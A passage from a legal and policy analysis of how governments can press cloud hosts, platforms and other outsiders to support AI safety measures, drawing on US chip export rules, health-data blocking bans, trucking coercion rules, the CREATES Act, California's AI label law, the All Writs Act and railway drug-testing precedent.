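| Verifier | Check customers' identities, the kind of work they run and its size | Probably, but not details of their code or training data |
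| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers that break the rules | Yes for a whole account, no for a single model inside it |

A record keeper only stores information, whereas a verifier has to examine it. For example, a government might require developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, as a US executive order did in 2023. The host can estimate the number:

calculations ≈ chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds × share of full speed.

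An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a typical precision. If a customer rents 50,000 of them for 60 days and runs them at 40% of full speed, the estimate is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶,

just over the limit. The host knows the number of chips and days from its bills, but it has to estimate the last figure from how the machines behave. At 35% the total would be about 0.9 × 10²⁶, and the customer would have nothing to report. The method is good at identifying very large projects and poor at settling cases close to the line.

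A customer could also claim that it had trained five smaller models instead of one large one. Heim and colleagues suggest that the customer tell the host what it used the chips for, and that the host check whether the machines' activity matches what the customer said. If it doesn't, the host can report the case to the regulator. Hosts would need to keep records in a common format, because otherwise a customer could split its work between two hosts and stay under the limit at each.

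Large developers sometimes own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules in these cases, so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. There is then no third party with a practical veto, but also no independent record keeper, because the company would be reporting on itself.

The proposal does less for ordinary safety measures than its breadth suggests, because it concerns companies that build or run the most advanced models on a large scale. Its definition of a compute provider also leaves out services that offer access to ready-made models, which seem to include Amazon's Bedrock and the service that runs the warehouse agent. Heim and colleagues say the four roles could still help if governments wanted to regulate these services. The warehouse company mostly needs its host to be a record keeper and to record what the agent decided,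 which is more revealing than computing use.

Making the host an enforcer would not help the company, because it would give the host more power over its customers, and the company's problem is that the host already has too much.

### American rules on who may rent computing power

The United States has worked on the verifier role for almost six years without completing a general rule. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would check the identities of foreign customers. The concern then was hackers who rented American servers. The department asked for comments that September. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

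The department combined the two in a January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs its export controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), cloud companies would have to run a written customer identification programme, keep track of all their customers' identities and verify the foreign ones. They would also have to make sure foreign resellers did the same, so that customers couldn't avoid the check by buying through a middleman. The National Law Review noted that the department could bar particular foreign people, or people in particular countries, from American cloud services.

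Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and there is no sign of a final rule. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*, shows nothing after that date, and the entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This removed the basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks, which Trump's own 2021 order had asked for.

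Remote access was another gap in export controls. The export law of 2018 lets the government control exports, re-exports and transfers of sensitive goods, but BIS did not count renting out a chip over the internet as an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore use them in a data centre in, say, Southeast Asia. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

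The bill would leave most decisions to BIS. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill does not specify which countries, chips or uses the controls should cover. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, supports the idea but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

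BIS then acted without the new law, through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and controls the chips rather than the service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the licence requirements. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data centre abroad already has the chips and later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

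The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100 chips. Running at full speed without a pause, these would need

10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than four years, to do the calculations that the 2023 order treated as the mark of a very large model. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one, so a customer cannot get round the limit by spreading one big training job over several linked sites. Someone who only wanted to run copies of a finished model could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

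According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires chip exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls the customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything. BIS thus gains influence over a foreign host that it could not easily inspect, because the host needs its next delivery of chips. The rule works like a flow-down clause, except that the pressure comes from the host's supplier instead of its customer. This solves the problem of the small customer whom the host can ignore, but few regulators control anything that hosts need as much as chips.

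Nvidia has also decided on its own to stop selling AI chips to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Its limit is much looser than the government's. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent out 49,000 under Nvidia's rule, but would need a licence for about 750 under the government's.

The rule may face a challenge like the one BSEE lost. For years BIS did not treat cloud services as exports, and 369 members of the House voted to give it power over them, which suggests it did not already have that power. But BIS has a stronger case than BSEE did, because export controls already covered how buyers use American goods abroad, and the new rule formally applies only to that use. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule is weaker where it makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of past arrangements. BIS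 is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

Congress may soon add to these controls. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three.

All these measures concern who rents the computers and where they come from. None would make a host keep a customer's safety logs or help it test a model. But they show that a government can require hosts to know their customers when it cares enough. An agency that licenses a data centre also has a direct relationship with it, and a legislature could use that relationship to impose other duties.

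### Why hosts make attractive targets

The strongest practical argument for regulating hosts is that there are few of them. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of the cloud market and run about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. The top three American banks, by comparison, hold 35% of their market. He recommends that Congress designate the cloud a critical infrastructure sector and require hosts to identify their customers. An agency could deal with three companies far more easily than with all the businesses that use AI. But an agency that supervised only those three would miss the remaining third of the market, and a customer with something to hide would go there. A test based on size or dependence, like the British one, would not catch a small host with several worrying customers.

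Hosts also already keep useful records for billing and managing their machines. Governments rely on businesses in similar ways. Airlines check passengers' identities, banks report suspicious payments, and hosts have to report child sexual abuse material. But regulators can learn little from records of computing use about how somebody uses a finished model. The warehouse agent, for example, might treat workers appallingly while using hardly any computing power.

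A host can also act quickly. It can close an account in minutes, whereas a regulator that fines a developer may wait years for the appeals to finish. When the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from accessing its newest models, AWS could quickly withdraw the models from Bedrock. But a mistaken order would take effect just as fast, and the customer would lose its service before anyone heard its side.

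### Objections and replies

Regulating a host can be a blunt way to deal with a problem in one customer's system. If a hospital group runs forty harmless programs and one unsafe AI system on the same account, closing the account stops all of them. Curl and Rozenshtein treat this as a general drawback of intervening early in the supply chain, because companies there serve many uses, good and bad. Heim and colleagues reply that a regulator could concentrate on a few very large customers, and that a host could slow or limit some of a customer's work until the regulator approved it. The objection is also weaker for marketplaces such as Bedrock than for rented machines, because a marketplace host runs the models itself and can withdraw just one of them, as AWS did in June.

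Customers worry about their trade secrets too. Ramzanali points out that the parents of the big cloud companies supply, compete with and invest in those companies' customers. Google, for instance, sells computing to Anthropic and competes with it. A duty to examine what customers are doing could give a host a legal excuse to study its rivals.

The most feasible checks need only information that the host already has, such as the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues would usually leave the detailed records with the host until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them. A regulator could measure the size of a project this way, but checking which data a developer used or whether it ran a safety test would require the host to look at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing might one day let a customer prove such things without revealing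 the rest of its code or data, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues still described this as a matter for research.

The risk of political abuse is harder to answer. A government that can tell three companies whom to serve could cut off a newspaper, a charity or an opponent's campaign without dealing with the target directly. Even a well-intentioned government can change policy abruptly. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in the November 2026 rule. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes that rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS, the expert agency, did not draft it.

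Much of this danger comes from the enforcer role, which an agency may not need to get a safety measure adopted. The British regime is a fairly good model. A minister decides which suppliers to designate, after hearing from them, and separate regulators supervise them. The regulators can restrict a supplier's dealings with financial firms only as a sanction for the supplier's own failings. Their job is to keep the service reliable, not to choose who receives it. A right of appeal to a tribunal, as in the UK government's plan for cyber security suppliers, would add a check on designation.

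Customers may also leave for hosts that the rules do not cover. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, a change he voted for. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the US rules. He fears that new limits on chips will help Chinese suppliers in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

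The satellite story is a fair warning, but the Huawei figure is weaker evidence. It counts chips shipped in China, where American export controls had kept out the best foreign ones, so it doesn't show that customers elsewhere are abandoning American suppliers. The objection also depends on what the rule requires. A buyer who cannot get a chip has a strong reason to look elsewhere, but a bank whose host must report outages to a regulator has much less reason to move and may prefer an inspected host.

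Regulators can sometimes still reach a host that moves abroad. The UK supervises Amazon's Luxembourg company because British banks use it, and the November rule applies to American chips in data centres anywhere in the world. Regulators can also agree on common terms, as British and EU financial supervisors have begun to do with a memorandum on sharing information and coordinating oversight. Heim and colleagues consider such cooperation essential to their scheme, because developers could otherwise train the largest models wherever the rules were loosest. A warehouse company is less mobile than those developers, since its staff, its customers and its duty to keep logs would all stay where they were.

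## Duties not to obstruct, and court orders against outsiders

Designation suits a few very large suppliers, but an agency could not supervise every hospital, retailer and website whose cooperation a safety measure might need. A legislature can instead give these outsiders a duty not to obstruct. They face no routine inspections and mostly carry on as before, but they break the law if they interfere with somebody else's compliance. American lawmakers have used such duties for health records, trucking and drug testing, and California will apply one to AI-generated content from 1 January 2027. Where no statute applies, a court can occasionally order an outsider to help.

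### The ban on blocking health information

After 2009, the US government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records, but many of those records never left the system that held them, partly because controlling a patient's records gives a hospital or software company an advantage over its competitors. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress banned "information blocking". ONC, the health department office that writes the detailed rules, explains in its *Enforcement Alert* that this covers any practice likely to prevent or substantially discourage people from obtaining, sharing or using electronic health records, unless the law requires it or an exception applies. The regulator therefore does not have to prove that anyone failed to get a record, and a fee or delay that would discourage most people from asking can be enough.

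The ban on information blocking applies to companies that make government-certified record software, networks that pass records between hospitals, and health care providers. McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions* explains that the test is stricter for the companies and networks. A software company breaks the law if it should have known its practice was likely to interfere with access to health records. A hospital breaks it only if it knows the practice is unreasonable, so a hospital that honestly misreads the rules is probably safe.

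The department's inspector general can fine a software company or network up to $1 million per violation, according to HHS OIG's *Information Blocking*. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $1,327,209 by January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *HHS Inflates Health Violation Fines for Fairness* (2026). Hospitals and doctors instead lose part of their payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. A software company can also lose its certification, and it would then lose customers, because hospitals need certified software to avoid a cut in their Medicare payments.

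### Which refusals the health rules permit

The most useful part of the ban for an AI regulator is its list of permitted refusals. Reed Smith's *HHS announces crackdown on health data blocking* lists nine exceptions, each with its own conditions. A regulator could easily adapt five of them to the case of the cloud host that will not keep the warehouse company's logs.

| Reason for refusing | What the refusing party must show | What a cloud host might say about the logs |
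|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A law sets a condition for sharing, such as the patient's consent, and nobody has met it | Data protection law requires a step that the warehouse company has not taken |
| Security | The refusal deals with a specific risk, and the party treats everyone alike | Storing these logs would expose other customers' data |
| Infeasibility | A disaster, a technical limit or an excessive burden prevents sharing; the party must explain in writing within ten business days | Its system cannot separate one customer's records from another's |
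| Manner | It offers the information in another workable form | It will not store the logs, but it will send them to the company's own storage |
| Fees | The charge reflects its costs, on the same basis for everyone, with a reasonable profit | It will keep the logs at a published price |

A refusal outside the list is not automatically unlawful, since the regulator still has to consider the facts. But the list lets a careful organisation be sure that its refusal complies with the rules, and it makes bad excuses easier to spot. Under rules like these, a host that cited privacy or security would have to name the law or risk and show that it treated other customers the same way. A host that refused logs to the warehouse company on security grounds while selling them to a bigger customer would have to justify the difference.

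The manner exception is the easiest to abuse, because a company can offer an alternative on terms it knows nobody will accept. In December 2025 ONC proposed to exclude offers above market rates, take-it-or-leave-it contracts and unconscionable terms from the exception. It left these changes out of its final rule in October 2026, but Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that they are still under review. A legislature that copied the list for AI would do well to include the market-rate condition from the start.

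The ban may already help the maker of brain-scan software get the diagnoses it needs from a hospital. US privacy law allows a hospital to disclose records to the maker of an FDA-regulated product so that it can check the product's safety, so that law alone would not excuse a refusal. But the maker would have to show that the hospital knew its refusal was unreasonable, and the ban covers only information the hospital already has. It would not require anyone to match each of the software's flags to a later diagnosis.

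ONC also dropped a proposal to state that "access" and "use" include those by autonomous AI systems. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), the ban still applies when automated technology is involved. Hospitals will keep their right to the records, but they may know less about the AI that processes them because the same rule removed requirements for certified software to document the predictive AI tools it includes.

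### Ten years of the health ban

The ban took years to become enforceable. Congress passed it in December 2016, ONC's rules took effect in April 2021, and the inspector general could not fine software companies until September 2023. Penalties for hospitals and doctors took effect in July 2024. *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026 and no enforcement since 2021.

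Becker's Hospital Review's *TEFCA reaches 500M health records exchanged* (2026) reported that ONC took its first steps that month, notifying certain software companies that they might be breaching their certification. The inspector general had also begun investigating, but officials would not say when penalties might follow, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key Takeaways From The 2026 ASTP Annual Meeting* (2026). In November, National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) still described the investigations as under way. The inspector general does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

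Real Time Medical Systems, a private company, got a result sooner by suing. It analyses nursing home records to warn staff when a resident's health is getting worse, and its software collected those records automatically from PointClickCare, which makes the record system for many nursing homes and had begun to offer a competing product. PointClickCare blocked the software with puzzles that were meant to tell people from machines but were often unreadable. The Act does not let companies sue over information blocking, so Real Time sued under Maryland's unfair competition law and cited the federal ban to show that the conduct was unfair. PointClickCare argued that it was protecting its systems. In *Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare* (2025), the Fourth Circuit upheld an order that stopped PointClickCare from blocking Real Time while the case continued, because PointClickCare was unlikely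 to meet the conditions of the exceptions it relied on.

Some evidence suggests that blocking has declined. Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, reports that fewer exchanges complain of it, though ONC thinks some companies may still do it often. The drop in complaints came before any fine, so the prospect of penalties may have been enough to deter many companies. Better technology for sharing records could equally explain the drop, and exchanges may not notice every case of blocking.

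### Threats against truck drivers

American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before a ten-hour rest. Customers who want their goods sooner sometimes press them to keep driving. McGuireWoods' *Between Care and Coercion* (2015) describes threats of lost jobs, lower pay and fewer loads against drivers who refused. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) could punish the trucking company for the resulting violation, but the pressure often came from outside the company.

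FMCSA's *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015) covers shippers, receivers and intermediaries such as freight brokers, as well as trucking companies. They may not threaten to withhold work or business to make a driver break certain safety rules, or punish a driver who has refused. The rule took effect on 29 January 2016. Fines run up to $16,000, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA's driver coercion rule published* (2015).

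The agency had first proposed a broader test. Suppose that a shipper wants a load delivered 700 miles away without an overnight stop. At an average of 60 miles an hour, the trip takes

700 ÷ 60 ≈ 11.7 hours,

which is over the limit. Under the proposal, the shipper could have been liable because it "should have known" this. McGuireWoods thought that this would have made shippers question drivers about every trip, and the agency removed it. Under the final rule, the driver has to object and say, at least in general terms, which safety rule the trip would break. Only a threat made after that counts.

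The change protects honest shippers, who cannot easily know how long a driver has been on the road. It also puts the burden on the driver, who has the most to lose. A driver has 90 days to complain to the agency and needs some evidence of the threat, which may have been made by phone. It is unclear how often the agency has fined shippers or brokers under the rule. The rule does not list any permitted threats, presumably because a threat is hardly ever justified. A shipper that simply finds another driver with enough hours left probably does not violate the rule.

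A similar rule for AI would help when a customer pressures the regulated party, a problem that flow-down clauses handle badly. Suppose the warehouse company tells the retailer that the law requires it to log the agent's decisions, and the retailer threatens to take its business elsewhere unless the logging stops. Under a rule like FMCSA's, that threat would be unlawful. But the warehouse company would have to report its best client to get the rule enforced, and the retailer could leave later and blame the price. The rule would be more useful to a supervisor whose manager threatens her with worse shifts for stopping the agent too often, since she has less reason to protect the person making the threat.

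### Samples for generic drug makers

A generic drug maker has to show the FDA that its copy behaves in the body like the original, so it needs samples of the original. Brand companies found that they could delay competition by refusing to sell any. Some cited FDA safety programmes that restrict who may handle a dangerous drug. The FDA could not make them sell, so in 2018 it resorted to publishing a list of drugs whose makers had allegedly withheld samples.

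Under the CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, the company that holds the FDA's approval for the original drug must supply the generic companies with enough of it on "commercially reasonable, market-based terms". If the samples have not arrived 31 days after a request, the generic company can sue in federal court. For drugs under the tightest safety programmes, it first needs the FDA's permission to handle them.

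The court can order the brand company to deliver the samples and pay the other side's legal costs. If the company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, it may also have to pay a sum large enough to deter it from doing the same again. The maximum is its revenue from the drug from the 31st day onwards. A company that earns $1 million a day from a drug and delivers the samples 121 days after the request could therefore owe at most

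(121 − 31) × $1 million = $90 million.

This is a much better deterrent than a fixed fine, because a brand company might willingly pay $16,000 a day to protect sales of $1 million a day.

The Act handles good reasons for refusing differently from the health ban. Congress dealt with them in advance, so that judges would not have to weigh them in each case. A brand company can defend itself by showing that it no longer sells the drug, that the generic company could have bought the drug from an ordinary wholesaler, or that it made a prompt and fair offer. It cannot simply cite safety, because the FDA has already decided whether the generic company can handle the drug safely. The Act also protects the brand company from liability if the generic company mishandles the samples.

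The threat of a lawsuit seems to work. Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics over samples of Galafold, a treatment for the rare genetic condition Fabry disease, and dropped the case when Amicus agreed to supply them, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva’s Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*. But quick settlements give judges few chances to interpret the CREATES Act. Gingery (2022), in *Is CREATES Act Equipped To Handle Biosimilar Complaints?*, thought courts might have to work out how it applies to close copies of drugs made from living cells.

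This method depends on a plaintiff with a strong reason to sue. Teva, for example, could not sell its version of Galafold without the samples. A warehouse company that cannot get logs from its host may not mind, particularly if the law excuses it when the logs are outside its control. An AI law modelled on the CREATES Act would suit a developer that must test its product on someone else's data before selling it. For logging and monitoring, which the regulated party would often rather avoid, the regulator or the people at risk would need the right to sue.

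The price would also be harder to judge. A court can compare a brand company's offer with what wholesalers pay for the same pills, but a hospital's diagnoses and a host's help with a test seldom have a market price.

### California's ban on removing AI labels

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires developers of image, video and audio generators to put a hidden label in their systems' output identifying the developer, the system and the time of creation. Websites often strip hidden data from uploaded files to save space and to avoid revealing where somebody took a photo. Even a correct label could therefore disappear when a user posts the picture.

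The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the Act to companies that could undo the developers' work. From 1 January 2027, a large platform may not knowingly strip the labels, or the digital signatures that vouch for them, as far as this is technically feasible. The rule covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly make available a model that leaves out the labels. These two provisions are duties not to obstruct. The bill also requires large platforms to look for labels and show users what they contain, and from 2028 it requires makers of new cameras and phones to offer a label for genuine recordings.

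The legislature changed these duties before they began. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces a law of 30 September 2026 that rewrites the platforms' part:

- The ban on stripping now also covers content that users download from the platform.
- Platforms can ignore labels that do not work with widely adopted technical standards.
- They do not have to keep or display personal information.

The last of these addresses the main good reason for stripping hidden data, since a platform can delete a photo's location and keep the label saying AI made it.

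A second law signed the same day, SB 1000, removed the original Act's threshold, which had limited the labelling duty to generators with more than a million monthly users. The change took effect immediately, so even a small developer must comply if its system is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). This also widens the ban on the download sites, which would now apparently have to refuse unlabelled image generators from hobbyists as well as large companies.

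How much the sites will have to do depends on the word "knowingly". A site with hundreds of thousands of models cannot easily test them all, and the law lets it wait until somebody complains. The ban also does not cover what happens after the download. A person who has the model's code and weights can often switch off the part that adds the label without the site finding out.

SB 1000 takes a similar approach to companies that license a generator and alter it. According to the text at CalMatters (2026), a developer that learns that a licensee has disabled the labels has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has another 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. Within roughly a week, the regulator hears about a company it may never have known of. But the developer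 has no duty to check on its licensees, so it may never learn of a change it would have to report.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, which the attorney general or a city or county lawyer can seek in court. For developers, platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation. A platform that stripped labels for a year would owe

365 × $5,000 = $1.825 million,

which is small change for a large social network, unless a court treated each stripped picture as its own violation. The daily rule does not mention the download sites at all, so a site that kept offering an unlabelled model might owe $5,000 once. That would make the ban on the sites very weak.

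Nobody appears to have challenged AB 853 in court so far, and there is no enforcement record because the duties on outsiders have not started. Companies have, however, sued over related laws. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over California's law on disclosing training data and appealed after a judge refused to suspend it. xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI law, with the US Justice Department's support, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In November 2026 Google, Meta and TikTok sued over a different California law that bars "addictive" features for children under 16. Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) reports that they rely on free speech and on the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

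The same arguments would work better against some parts of AB 853 than others. Making a platform display information about a picture compels speech, which American courts often examine closely, although they are more tolerant of plain factual disclosures. The ban on deleting a developer's label is the narrowest duty and probably the safest in court. It compels much less, because the platform can leave the file unchanged and need not endorse anything.

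### Court orders under the All Writs Act

Even when no statute forbids an outsider to interfere, an American regulator may be able to ask a federal court for help. The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. The leading case on outsiders is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had a court's permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones, but to do this unnoticed they needed to lease lines from the telephone company. The company refused, partly because it feared that its help would lead to widespread invasions of privacy, and suggested that the agents run their own cables. The agents searched the neighbourhood for four days without finding a place where the suspects would not notice.

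The Supreme Court upheld an order to help, by five votes to four. It held that the Act reaches people who have done nothing wrong but are "in a position to frustrate the implementation of a court order". That is close to a definition of a practical veto. The majority relied on three main considerations:

1. The company was not too far removed from the case, because the suspects were using its lines.
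2. The order was not a heavy burden. The company used such recording devices itself, for example to check bills, and the FBI would pay for the lines.
3. The agents could not have done the job without the company.

Judges also ask whether Congress has dealt with the matter. In a 1985 case about transporting prisoners to court, the Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Act to replace a procedure that a specific statute sets out.

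The limits became clearer in 2016, when the US government wanted Apple to help it open locked iPhones. In San Bernardino, California, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the protections on a phone used by a man who had helped kill 14 people. HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case* sets out the argument for the order, which follows the three considerations from 1977. Apple replied that the government was making it create a new tool that would endanger all its customers if it leaked. The government dropped the case in March after an outside company opened the phone, so no higher court ruled on it.

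In New York, the request was easier to satisfy. The phone belonged to a man who had admitted drug offences, it ran an older system that Apple could already bypass, and Apple had helped in many similar cases. In *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016), Orenstein, a federal magistrate judge, still refused to order Apple to help. He held that the Act did not permit the order and that he would not have issued it even if it had. One reason was that Congress had considered requiring companies such as Apple to give this kind of help and had not done so. He also thought the burden unreasonable, given the combined effect of many such orders and the harm to Apple's reputation, according to Midpage's *In re Apple, Inc*. Finally, he found that the government had not proved it needed Apple's help, because it had contradicted itself about what other companies could do.

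The two judges reached opposite results within two weeks, and the appeal in New York ended without a decision after somebody gave investigators the passcode. Orenstein's view of Congress is the most debatable part of his ruling. Bills fail for many reasons, and the government could fairly argue that only an enacted law should limit the courts. But his view would be a serious problem for an AI regulator, because if Congress had debated a duty on cloud hosts and left it out of the final statute, a judge who agreed with him would refuse to impose that duty by court order.

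### Could a court make a host keep a safety measure running?

Suppose an American law required the warehouse company to log its agent's decisions, and the regulator sued the company for failing to do so. If the court ordered the company to keep logs and the host announced that it would switch off the logging feature the following month, the regulator could ask the court for an order against the host.

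On the first consideration, the regulator has a strong case, because the agent runs on the host's computers. The burden depends on what the order requires. Leaving an existing feature switched on for one paying customer resembles supplying leased lines, as the telephone company had to do. Building a logging system the host has never offered resembles writing the software demanded of Apple. On necessity, the host would argue that the customer could record the traffic on its own machines or move to a competitor. The regulator would win that argument only if neither was possible in the time available.

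Courts have long used the All Writs Act to keep things as they are until they can decide a case. In *FTC v. Dean Foods* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed an appeals court to halt a merger temporarily at an agency's request, because the court could not have properly undone the merger afterwards. Deleted logs are just as hard to recover. A judge would probably be much more willing to order a host to keep the logs for three months while a case continues than to make it run a safety measure indefinitely.

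A host that ignored an order of this kind would be in contempt of court and could face mounting fines. Even without the All Writs Act, a court's order to the warehouse company binds anyone who knows of it and actively helps the company evade it. This would cover a host that agreed with the company to delete the logs, but not one that merely declined to offer logging.

The Act cannot replace a statute, however. The regulator needs a court case in which the host's help is necessary, and the order would cover only that case. If the warehouse company has no duty because it does not control the logs, the court has nothing to enforce and so no basis for an order against the host. A regulator with 500 such companies would need 500 orders, and the host could contest the burden each time.

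The Act would be even weaker against employees. A 1932 statute bars federal courts from issuing most orders against strikes, so a judge who could use the Act to make a telephone company lease out a line could not have used it to stop the Camden longshoremen from striking over their hats.

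## Overriding private agreements and the legal limits on doing so

A duty not to obstruct helps little when the obstacle is the regulated party's own promise. For example, the warehouse company may have signed a collective agreement that bans records naming individual workers, and a contract with the retailer that bans copies of the retailer's customer data. The union and the retailer do nothing wrong by insisting on these terms. A legislature can respond with an override, which displaces such agreements.

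### What an override changes

If a law requires a company to keep a log, courts will generally refuse to enforce a contract that forbids the log, even if the law does not mention contracts. Wording that expressly overrides contracts matters more when the law only permits a safety measure. A company that is allowed but not required to keep logs can lawfully promise its union not to, and the promise remains binding unless the legislature overrides it. Express wording also prevents excuses, such as the argument an employer might make under Article 26 of the AI Act that a union contract had put the logs outside its control.

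Overriding a private agreement removes a reason for refusing to cooperate, but it doesn't make anyone cooperate. If the retailer's clause were overridden, the warehouse company could archive records it already holds without owing damages. But a cloud host that never built a logging feature would still lack one, and supervisors could still neglect to read the logs. Overrides therefore work much better when a third party withholds consent than when it withholds access or labour.

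### Drug tests on American railways

American railways' own Rule G banned using alcohol or drugs at work, but no federal rule backed it up. The Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Rules Ban Narcotics, Alcohol on Job* quotes Jim Burnett, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, as saying that under federal rules "a railroad engineer can consume a bottle of whiskey while at the controls".

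The Justice Department's *Brief for the Petitioners* (1988) describes the evidence the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had when it decided to act. A 1979 study of seven large railways classed 23% of operating staff as problem drinkers and found that 13% had drunk on duty at least once in a year. Only 4% of the problem drinkers were getting help through an employee assistance programme. The usual penalty for breaking Rule G was dismissal, which partly explained why colleagues covered for each other in what the agency called a "conspiracy of silence".

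For 1975 to 1983, the agency identified 45 accidents and incidents in which the errors of impaired employees had killed 34 people and injured 66. It then added three accidents from 1984. That makes 48, the minimum that Sweedler and Gossard, in *Substance abuse testing for U.S. railroads*, give for the whole decade. The death toll works out at

34 ÷ 9 ≈ 3.8 a year,

which is low for a national railway network. But railways did not regularly test crews after accidents, so the true figure was probably higher. The agency wanted the tests partly to find out.

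Its rule took effect in November 1985. Railways had to take blood and urine samples from employees involved in serious accidents, such as fatal ones. Anyone who refused could not do safety-sensitive work for nine months. The rule also allowed, but did not require, railways to order breath or urine tests in other situations, such as after a crew ignored a signal.

The override mattered most for these optional tests. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) explains that the agency intended its rule to override collective agreements and arbitration awards, and that it barred railways from bargaining away their power to test. Otherwise a union could have accepted lower pay in return for a promise not to test, and other unions would probably have asked for the same promise.

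The unions sued, and in 1988 a federal appeals court struck the rule down, holding that an accident alone gives no reason to suspect any particular crew member. The Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two.

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government but not by private employers. The Supreme Court held that even the optional tests counted as government searches, partly because the government's override had removed every legal barrier to them. If an American AI regulator overrides union contracts so that employers can monitor their staff, the monitoring may likewise have to meet constitutional standards that don't normally apply to private employers.

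The railway tests met those standards. Alcohol and drugs leave the bloodstream quickly, so waiting for a warrant could destroy the evidence. The rule specified when a railway could test, which gave supervisors little room to single anyone out. An impaired engineer could also kill many people before anyone noticed a problem. The majority stressed that the tests were meant to prevent accidents rather than to help prosecutors, in a passage included in LibreTexts' *The Warrant Requirement*, which reprints much of the opinion.

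Even so, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives Association*, the Court had never before approved searches of the body without individual suspicion, except after an arrest or in prison. After studying the rule's first full year, the National Transportation Safety Board told the rail unions in its *Safety Recommendation* (1988) that it was still concerned about employees who drank or took drugs on the job. In 1991 Congress wrote testing, including random testing, into statute.

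### What the rule left to bargaining

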